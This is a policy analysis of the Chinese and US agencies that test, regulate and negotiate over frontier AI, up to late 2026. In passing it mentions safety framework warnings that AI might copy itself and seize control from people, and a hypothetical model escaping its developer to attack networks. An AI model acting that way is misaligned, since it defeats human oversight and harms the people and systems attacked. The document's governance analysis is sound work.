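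Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must register the model with the CAC and put it through safety tests. The main purpose is political. The 2023 rules require services to follow "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Technical standards specify how companies should sample and label their training data and the model's answers. CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, a survey of these standards by a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear how closely companies will follow them as they rush to release new models.

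The CAC also polices services after release. In the spring of 2026 it began a four-month campaign against AI abuses, its second in two years. According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), the new targets included AI agents and data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. In April the CAC and four other agencies had issued a rule on AI companions that took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final rule as softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children.

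These powers let the CAC keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. It has much less authority over a model that a company trains and uses only internally, because the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public. The registration system would probably not detect a model that got out of control during development. The CAC also cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) once people abroad have copies.

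Over about the past two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have added other risks to their work, including psychological harm and cyber attacks that use AI. In early September 2026, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that the regulator had flagged loss of human control and the misuse of AI in biology. It is less clear how much this has changed what the CAC enforces. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far, and that Beijing would respond better to joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. The CAC's experts seem to be writing about a wider range of risks than its staff currently test for.

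The CAC has had some contact with foreigners, but seldom the kind an AI agreement would need. In the early 2010s it dealt extensively with American technology companies that hoped to enter China. It also organises the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where a report on managing the risks of advanced AI appeared in November 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report, according to AI Safety in China. CAC officials went to Washington in 2015 and Geneva in 2024 in larger delegations. Sheehan does not think they have much experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign governments.

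The CAC could credibly promise that Chinese companies would run a particular test before opening a service to the public, because it could make the test a condition of registration. It has no such power over the armed forces or the intelligence services.

### The standards committee, the emergency team and Framework 2.0

The CAC relies on two subordinate bodies for technical work. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and CNCERT coordinates the national response to computer emergencies. Under the CAC's guidance, they published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025.

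The first version warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 gives loss of control more attention. It also covers the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and in making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the dangers. They highlight a growing worry about the abuse of open-source models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

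The framework is not law, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It has influence because TC260 uses it to plan new technical standards, which the CAC can then build into its compulsory tests. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group on AI safety (WG9), according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Two months later the group met in Shanghai with more than 350 attendees to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260 had issued version 3.0 of the framework by 23 September, just before Xi's state visit.

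The standards have so far lagged behind the framework. According to AI Safety in China, the country's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms and left out the emerging risks of frontier models. WG9 may address those risks, but a proposed standard can take a long time to become a test that companies must pass.

WG9 is also one of the few places where American companies already take part in drafting China's safety standards. *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), by SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports that WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Dell. These companies probably know more about the drafting process than most American officials do.

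CNCERT's work is relevant to the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September. On 18 May 2026, CNCERT announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity testing* (2026). In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for classifying AI security incidents, grading their severity and responding to them. Chinese officials therefore have terms for describing incidents, although the guidelines do not explicitly address the risks of frontier models.

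### The industry ministry

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees MIIT, a ministry of the State Council. MIIT is responsible for the use of AI in industry. It also signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. At a press conference in August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Most industrial standards have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the number is a better measure of MIIT's reach than of safety.

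The ministry's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests and certifies models. Its Fangsheng platform checks their answers for violent content, gender bias and offences against public morality. One of its benchmarks apparently also checks for answers requesting rights for the model itself.

MIIT has also taken over the rules on ethics review, in which a committee examines a sensitive research project. MOST led the early push to make these reviews compulsory, but MIIT took the lead when the government wrote them into a final regulation for AI in 2025. Xin said the authorities were organising AI ethics reviews in several cities.

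MIIT often relies on voluntary commitments from companies. According to Singer and colleagues, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance drafted under MIIT's guidance. AI Safety in China reported that thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents in February 2026. These commitments resemble the voluntary ones American companies have made, so the two governments could compare them without either changing its laws.

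MIIT sent officials to the cybercrime dialogue in 2015 and to Geneva, and Zhang represented China at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In talks, the ministry could offer CAICT's test methods and agree to align industrial standards. But the CAC decides whether a chatbot can be released to the public, so MIIT could not promise to hold one back.

### The planning commission

The NDRC is China's economic planning agency, and officials and scholars often call it a "super ministry" because of its power over funding. Its involvement in AI began with data centres, starting with a project to place computing capacity in the west of the country for users in the east. It now leads the AI+ plan, the State Council's 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy.

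Beijing has never announced the NDRC's coordinating role. Sheehan infers it from conversations and from the NDRC's signature on regulations. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works. The Asia Society analysis describes task forces that borrow staff from other ministries. It also describes a reported leading group on semiconductors whose office at the NDRC includes an AI unit. Huang Ru, an NDRC vice-chair and microelectronics specialist, reportedly manages that unit.

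The two accounts are compatible, but both rely partly on what insiders said. The public evidence is thinner. Besides the signatures, it includes the AI+ plan and an initiative that the NDRC released with the CAC around the World AI Conference in July 2026, which DigiChina's *Forum* discusses. This evidence is consistent with the NDRC being a coordinator, but also with it being a strong ministry that the others have to consult.

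The NDRC formally answers to the State Council, where Ding Xuexiang supervises it. Its chairman, Zheng Shanjie, is a protégé of He Lifeng, who ran the commission until he became vice premier. Sheehan says he does not know what effect these overlapping ties have. They might help a negotiator get a decision, or they might give two senior leaders a chance to block one.

The NDRC has more diplomatic experience than its domestic mandate suggests, because its officials led China's climate negotiations until another ministry took over in 2018. On AI, it could commit money and computing capacity, and perhaps bring other ministries into the talks. It does not test models, and according to the Asia Society analysis, it concentrates on data centres and industrial policy and does little on the safety of frontier models.

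### The science ministry

MOST lost some influence over AI rules in the 2023 reorganisation but gained a more direct line to the leadership. It is now the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body under Ding, the sixth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee. MOST gave up side responsibilities such as agricultural science and now concentrates on strategy and on technologies that China cannot yet make itself. People in China told Sheehan that MOST is meant to be China's version of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, although MOST also funds research.

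In 2021 an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, under the Ministry of Science and Technology, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. When Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, China sent one of the ministry's vice ministers, Wu Zhaohui, a former AI scientist.

Ding spoke about the dangers of AI at Davos in January 2025, comparing reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American research institute MIRI, quotes his remarks. The speech shows what a senior leader was willing to say in public, but it did not commit any ministry to act.

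American officials who want China's leaders to hear their view of where AI is heading have good reason to speak to MOST. The ministry could also agree to joint research or fund Chinese work on safety. It now has only an indirect role in regulating companies, so any promise about their models would have to come from the CAC.

### The Foreign Ministry

The head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control also holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The same official therefore handles both nuclear arms control and AI, and could link the two if the leadership wanted that.

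The foreign ministry has far more experience with foreigners than the domestic agencies do. It published Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China has held an intergovernmental AI dialogue with Britain. On 16 July 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a 29-country body based in Shanghai.

The ministry depends on outside experts for technical questions, especially those at Tsinghua University, where former vice foreign minister Fu Ying is honorary dean of an AI governance institute. Their advice helps it draft principles, but it has no staff who can judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

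The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, also deals with the United States on AI. On 24 September 2026 it announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", and called for the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to a Xinhua report on his remarks (2026).

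The Foreign Ministry could agree on the wording of a joint statement or on China's position at the United Nations. But if the statement required anything of Chinese companies, the ministry would have to persuade the CAC or MIIT to act, because it doesn't outrank either.

### The two security ministries

The Ministry of Public Security investigates crimes committed with AI, and its cybersecurity bureau enforces rules that require companies to protect their networks according to how sensitive the networks are. Because of its work in the cybercrime dialogue, the ministry could credibly offer to help the United States investigate a fraud case or an attack on infrastructure.

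The role of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, is less clear. Sheehan writes that it takes part in testing related to weaknesses in software. In a September 2026 article, its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen warned that AI makes it easier to find flaws in computer systems and write malicious software, and that hostile forces use it to spread political rumours. The article appeared in a magazine published by the CAC, which may mean that the ministry wants more influence over the regulator's work.

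Any promise to limit the use of AI in hacking would depend heavily on the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, as the 2015 promise on commercial cybertheft did.

### Why CnAISDA is not a state testing body

In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced models. In 2024, as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, foreign specialists told China that it needed its own to be considered for an invitation. Several groups competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Beijing eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 around the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes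 it as China's attempt to join international discussions after being left out of the network.

Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. This arrangement spared the government from having to choose one of them. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget in mid-2025, and the website was only in English. The Chinese name puts development before safety, reversing the order in the English name.

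Outsiders don't seem to know exactly how CnAISDA relates to the government. Fu Ying has written that the government supported its creation. Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC, and Singer and colleagues also considered this possible, but no published document confirms it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called it an engagement platform rather than a supervision system.

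This had not changed by the summer of 2026. CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on 18 July, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the association as "representing China" and as a platform for dialogue with safety institutes elsewhere. It promises more research on evaluation, but the test methods presented at the workshop came from member institutions.

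Those members have become much better at testing. Triolo, who also attended the Shanghai conference, thinks foreigners may have been wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was, because Beijing is spreading the work across a network of specialised bodies. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable of them. It trains large models, and its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models. Local bodies are also involved, including a data and AI security testing centre that opened in March, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

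The Shanghai laboratory is not a state inspector. Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to show it an unreleased model, or that its findings affect whether the CAC approves a service. It also develops models that compete with the ones it might evaluate. This is China's version of the gap between expertise and authority, since the CAC can block a public service but the best testers work elsewhere.

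Zhou Bowen may be narrowing the gap between expertise and authority. He directs the laboratory and also chairs WG9, so the head of China's strongest testing team now leads the drafting of standards that the CAC could enforce. This link would be modest but practical, provided the CAC adopts the group's work.

American agencies would also have trouble working with some members. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the Entity List since 2025, so sending its scientists controlled software for a joint test would generally require a licence.

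### Who has power and who talks to Americans

The bodies described above mostly fit Sheehan's observation that those with real power are often not the ones used to talking to Americans. The scientists in CnAISDA have worked with Western colleagues for years but cannot bind a company. Cai Qi is above the main regulator and close to Xi, but he has no regular American counterpart on AI. At a lower level, the CAC has more power over AI than the Foreign Ministry but less experience talking to Americans.

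There are exceptions. He Lifeng has both political power and long experience negotiating with Americans, and the Ministry of Public Security had authority over the police work it discussed with them. In both cases, Beijing had decided it wanted regular contact on the subject. Officials can therefore get used to talking with Americans when the leadership permits it, and those at the CAC might do so over several rounds of an AI dialogue.

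People without formal power may also have influence. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of unprecedented risks and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have helped shape the leaders' thinking. The similar language is some evidence for this, but the leaders could have got the same ideas from the CAC or the security services, who have their own reasons to want more monitoring.

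Much of this picture is informed inference, because outsiders usually cannot see who won an argument between ministries. They can check who signed a regulation, who holds a published post and which agencies attended a meeting. Sheehan calls parts of his own account informed speculation and says he has learned a lot from another Asia Society project on Chinese politics, so his agreement with the Asia Society analysis is not fully independent confirmation. Even people inside the industry can be unaware of what the government is considering. In July 2026 the heads of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, while Reuters and the *Financial Times* were reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

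| Body | Answers to | Mandate on AI | Main limit in talks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Cai Qi | Binding rules; registration and testing of public services; guides TC260 and CNCERT | Little practice with foreign officials; weak hold on models not offered to the public | Powers documented; weight given to extreme risks uncertain |
| MIIT | State Council; Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Industrial standards, ethics review, testing through CAICT | Cannot approve or block public services alone | Documented |
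| NDRC | State Council; Ding Xuexiang, with ties to He Lifeng | AI+ plan, computing capacity, coordination of ministries | Does not test models | AI+ role documented; coordinating role inferred |
| MOST | State Council; Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding | Advice to leaders, research funding | Only an indirect part in regulation | Posts documented; influence inferred |
| Foreign Ministry | State Council; Central Foreign Affairs Commission | International AI talks | Cannot direct domestic agencies; no technical staff for judging models | Documented |
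| Ministry of Public Security | State Council; Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Cybercrime and network protection | Speaks only for police matters | Documented |
| Ministry of State Security | State Council; Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Intelligence; some testing for software flaws | Secrecy; unlikely to discuss its own operations | Testing role known mainly from Sheehan |
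| CnAISDA | Unclear; possibly the NDRC | Represents China among AI safety institutes | No power over companies; its members do the testing | Function documented; tie to the NDRC unconfirmed |

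## US bodies with authority over AI

In late 2026, the US officials who could test an AI model, make an American company act on the results, discuss the matter with foreigners, or commit the president were mostly different people, and several were new to their jobs. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so American agencies, like Chinese ones, rely on powers they received for other purposes.

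### Who tests the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their advanced models under voluntary agreements. According to the Asia Society analysis, CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but cannot license a model or stop a release.

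The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as good for innovation. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to obey the same order. The centre's website still uses both abbreviations.

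NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's mandate. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from "adversary" countries, looks for backdoors in them, and is supposed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. These duties make CAISI an awkward counterpart for China. Chinese scientists might be glad to compare test methods with its engineers, but those engineers also assess Chinese companies' models for the American government.

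CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. The Asia Society analysis attributes this to his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head. Raman had joined NIST in June.

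CAISI's publications have also been irregular. In June administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order. The pause seems to have been partial or temporary, because the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If both accounts are right, CAISI kept reporting on Chinese models but dropped the subject most likely to irritate Beijing, though that decision may have had nothing to do with the coming talks.

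Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models at the Top Secret level to see whether they could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The government and Anthropic also jointly developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are receiving the method through an industry group. According to the Asia Society analysis, no other part of the government had regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models. Only people with security clearances can see the results, so the laboratories could tell a Chinese delegation very little about them.

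### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gives the main task to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA). They had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

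The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War. The Commerce Secretary has only a consulting role in designing the system, through the director of NIST. An earlier draft left the Commerce Secretary out of those consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order does not name CAISI, the State Department or the Energy Department, but it lets the three lead departments coordinate with other agencies.

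The definition of a covered frontier model depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify.

The order also told the three departments to design a voluntary framework for companies. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the trusted partners get the model. The partners, in turn, may get it well before the public does. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

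Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA's designation is not voluntary. The agency can classify a model as covered using tests that the developer may never see and cannot contest. But the designation alone does not oblige the company to do anything, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Companies therefore had to worry mainly about what the government might do to a covered model by other means.

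### Export rules applied to a model

Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, according to the Asia Society analysis. Commerce's export control officials applied them to bar foreign nationals from using one of the models, Fable 5, because hostile governments and others might "jailbreak" it (get around its safeguards).

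US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A public AI service cannot easily check each user's nationality, which is probably why a ban on foreign users cut off Americans' access to the model too.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI had acted under pressure from the administration and had said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

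Commentators disagree about how voluntary the new system is. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the June order really created involuntary preapproval. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the order invokes no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and expects courts to quickly block any attempt to impose it. Both have a point. The June order gave the government no new power over Anthropic, but Congress had already given power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the administration was willing to use it. A company that has seen this happen may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. But a court might well object to using export law to decide what Americans can use at home.

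CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, but CAISI needs developers to trust it with unreleased models, while BIS exists to keep technology away from adversaries. BIS also controls exports of the chips that Beijing most wants. A developer might hesitate to show CAISI a weakness if it thought BIS would find out.

BIS has enforcement problems of its own. Former officials allege in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of smuggled chips, and they describe chaos and micromanagement under Lutnick. These claims come from people who have left the department, but they are consistent with the backlog of checks that its own auditors found.

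The events of June showed that the US government can stop an American company from offering a model, which few people would have assumed in 2024. But Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach at the time as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. An American delegation could promise Beijing that the government would hold back dangerous models, but it would struggle to explain when, under which law, and on whose decision.

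### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework might have answered those questions, but the White House would not describe its contents or say who had seen it when it announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies eligible to take part would learn the details.

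Some of the framework's terms have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, will review them. During the review, the government will keep the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have limited access to it.

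The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which include most of the Chinese models that worry Washington. If American officials asked Beijing to review DeepSeek's next open-weight model before release, Chinese officials could reply that Washington doesn't ask the same of American companies.

The government has kept the framework secret despite a lawsuit. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies were sued in early September over the missing details and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the critics. The White House had still not released the framework a week later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops companies from sharing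 models with foreign governments. This matters for the talks with China because such a restriction would make a joint test of an American model impossible.

Some members of Congress want to move the whole system. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Such an agency would also be much easier for foreigners to talk to than the NSA.

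### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which those who can test AI models lack power over them and those with power cannot test them. Evaluators of frontier models need specialised skills to notice abilities that emerge unexpectedly, judge whether a benchmark score means what it seems to, and work out how the risk changes with the way a company deploys the model. CAISI's staff have learned to do this through regular contact with the leading companies. The security agencies are good at assessing enemies and software flaws, but they did not build their teams to test frontier models.

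The June order narrowed the gap for one risk, hacking. The NSA has expertise in both hacking and AI, and its director can now formally declare a model dangerous enough to count as covered, but still cannot stop the company from releasing it. The gap has hardly changed for biological risks, because CAISI does the unclassified testing and the new designation does not cover biology. The nuclear testers are in the Energy Department, which has no named role in the order.

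The Asia Society analysis calls the authority to monitor, evaluate and release frontier models basically non-existent, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models only partly fits that description. The analysis also reports the export restriction on Fable 5, and BIS clearly had authority over who could use that model. BIS probably lacked a team able to judge how serious the jailbreak was, since its licensing officers mostly deal with goods such as chips and machine tools. CAISI has people who could judge it. Both bodies are in the same department and answer to Lutnick, who could have closed the gap with an instruction. Whether CAISI advised on the decision does not seem to be public.

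In October the White House planned a different remedy. It would move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a story in The Information, a technology news site. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited in the spring to co-manage the centre. The move would bring testers closer to decision-makers but give them no legal power. Cairncross lost his job about five weeks later.

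The best AI testers in the US are government employees, unlike China's, so Washington could send them to a meeting more easily. But the US has fewer written AI rules than China for them to explain.

### Who can speak abroad

The State Department is the usual channel to foreign governments. Even when another department leads, American law requires it to consult the Secretary of State before concluding an international agreement.

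Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganisation in 2025 split up the State Department's work on technology. It closed the office of the envoy who had helped lead the Geneva talks. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which had reported to the deputy secretary since its creation in 2022, moved under the official responsible for economic affairs. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which deals with hostile uses of cyber tools, AI and space technology, went to the under secretary for arms control. The department also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus.

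A Chinese diplomat who wants to discuss AI at the State Department must therefore first decide whether it is an economic or a security matter. The under secretary on the economic side, Jacob Helberg, runs Pax Silica, a programme to secure supply chains for American AI data centres. According to the Asia Society analysis, the arms control side is the natural home for talks about strategic stability, but an arms control approach would probably not suit talks about commercial models. The June order gives neither office a named role, so American diplomats would be negotiating over a review system that other agencies run.

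Kratsios also deals with foreign governments. He heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which helped write the administration's 2025 AI plan, and the June order requires the NSA director to consult him, among others. His most plausible counterpart is Yin Hejun, China's science minister. But OSTP faces a restriction that most US agencies do not.

### The Wolf Amendment

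In April 2011 Congress passed a spending law that barred NASA and OSTP from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law specifically authorised it. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds both bodies, wrote the clause. He had long criticised China's human rights record and was worried about espionage.

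That May, within weeks of the ban, OSTP staff took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington, one on innovation policy and the other the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The Justice Department advised in September that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in October that OSTP had broken the ban and had therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending money that Congress has not made available. The spending at issue was about $3,500. The auditors did not rule on the constitutional argument, because they treat any law as valid unless a court says otherwise.

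Congress softened the clause in the next year's funding law. OSTP may now work with China if it certifies to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology or data that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. Later versions required OSTP to consult the FBI and lengthened the notice period to 30 days.

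Congress has kept renewing the clause, including in the funding act for fiscal year 2026. That act covered spending up to 30 September 2026, but stopgap funding laws normally carry such conditions forward, so the limit very probably still applies. It is closer to a slow permission procedure than to a ban, because Kratsios could still meet Yin in September 2026, either by certifying the meeting beforehand or by relying on the Justice Department's view of the president's powers.

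A procedure that requires 30 days' notice is inconvenient for planned talks and useless in an emergency. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese networks, OSTP could not wait a month to discuss the technical details. The clause may also affect the three CAISI officials. As Commerce employees, they could talk to Chinese scientists without certifying anything to Congress, but the Wolf Amendment could apply to them if they work for Kratsios's office. In that case, the White House would have brought its best model testers closer to decision-makers but made it harder for them to talk to their Chinese counterparts.

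### The Department of War and the NSA

The Secretary of War can turn a president's promise on military AI into binding rules for American forces without waiting for Congress. The main existing rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field them.

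This gives Washington an obvious way to carry out the November understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Chinese negotiators would be right to ask whether the understanding requires anything that the directive doesn't already.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office helps the armed forces adopt AI and could explain the technical side of such a rule, within the limits that section 1201 places on contacts with the PLA. The department is also an important customer of AI companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It can ask a good deal of them through contracts, but those contracts do not govern what the companies sell to others.

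The NSA's director also heads U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations. So the person who decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking could also use such a model in those operations. Beijing would struggle to see him as a neutral safety regulator, as Washington would if China gave the job to its Ministry of State Security. The Asia Society analysis expresses doubt that the NSA belongs in the first rounds of a dialogue. But any American who promised to share the covered model threshold, or a result based on it, would need the NSA's consent.

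### Who can commit the president

In practice, the authority of Trump's representatives depends on how much he trusts them, and no post by itself lets an official commit him to an agreement. The White House jobs most directly concerned with AI changed hands repeatedly in 2026.

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, or "AI czar", stepped down in March. In early October, after the first round of talks with China, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his next AI czar. Clayton was chosen to lead a new body, according to Chen (2026) in *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His role includes broad domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

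The Office of the National Cyber Director had been the main rival for control of AI policy. Its usual work is coordinating network defence, but under Cairncross it played a large part in drafting the June order. On 19 November Trump picked Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross, and the White House did not explain his departure, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Selects Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Clayton is to run the office until the Senate confirms her, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026).

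CISA, one of the three lead agencies in the June order, had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, in November. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* that the agency is also rebuilding after staff cuts.

Clayton holds three posts, so one official can now coordinate the intelligence agencies, AI policy and cyber policy, which could make it easier for the government to settle on a position. But he is an odd counterpart for China. His closest equivalent by title is Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who does not usually negotiate with Americans. As AI czar, he would be better matched with whoever coordinates AI at the National Development and Reform Commission, but Beijing has never publicly said who that is.

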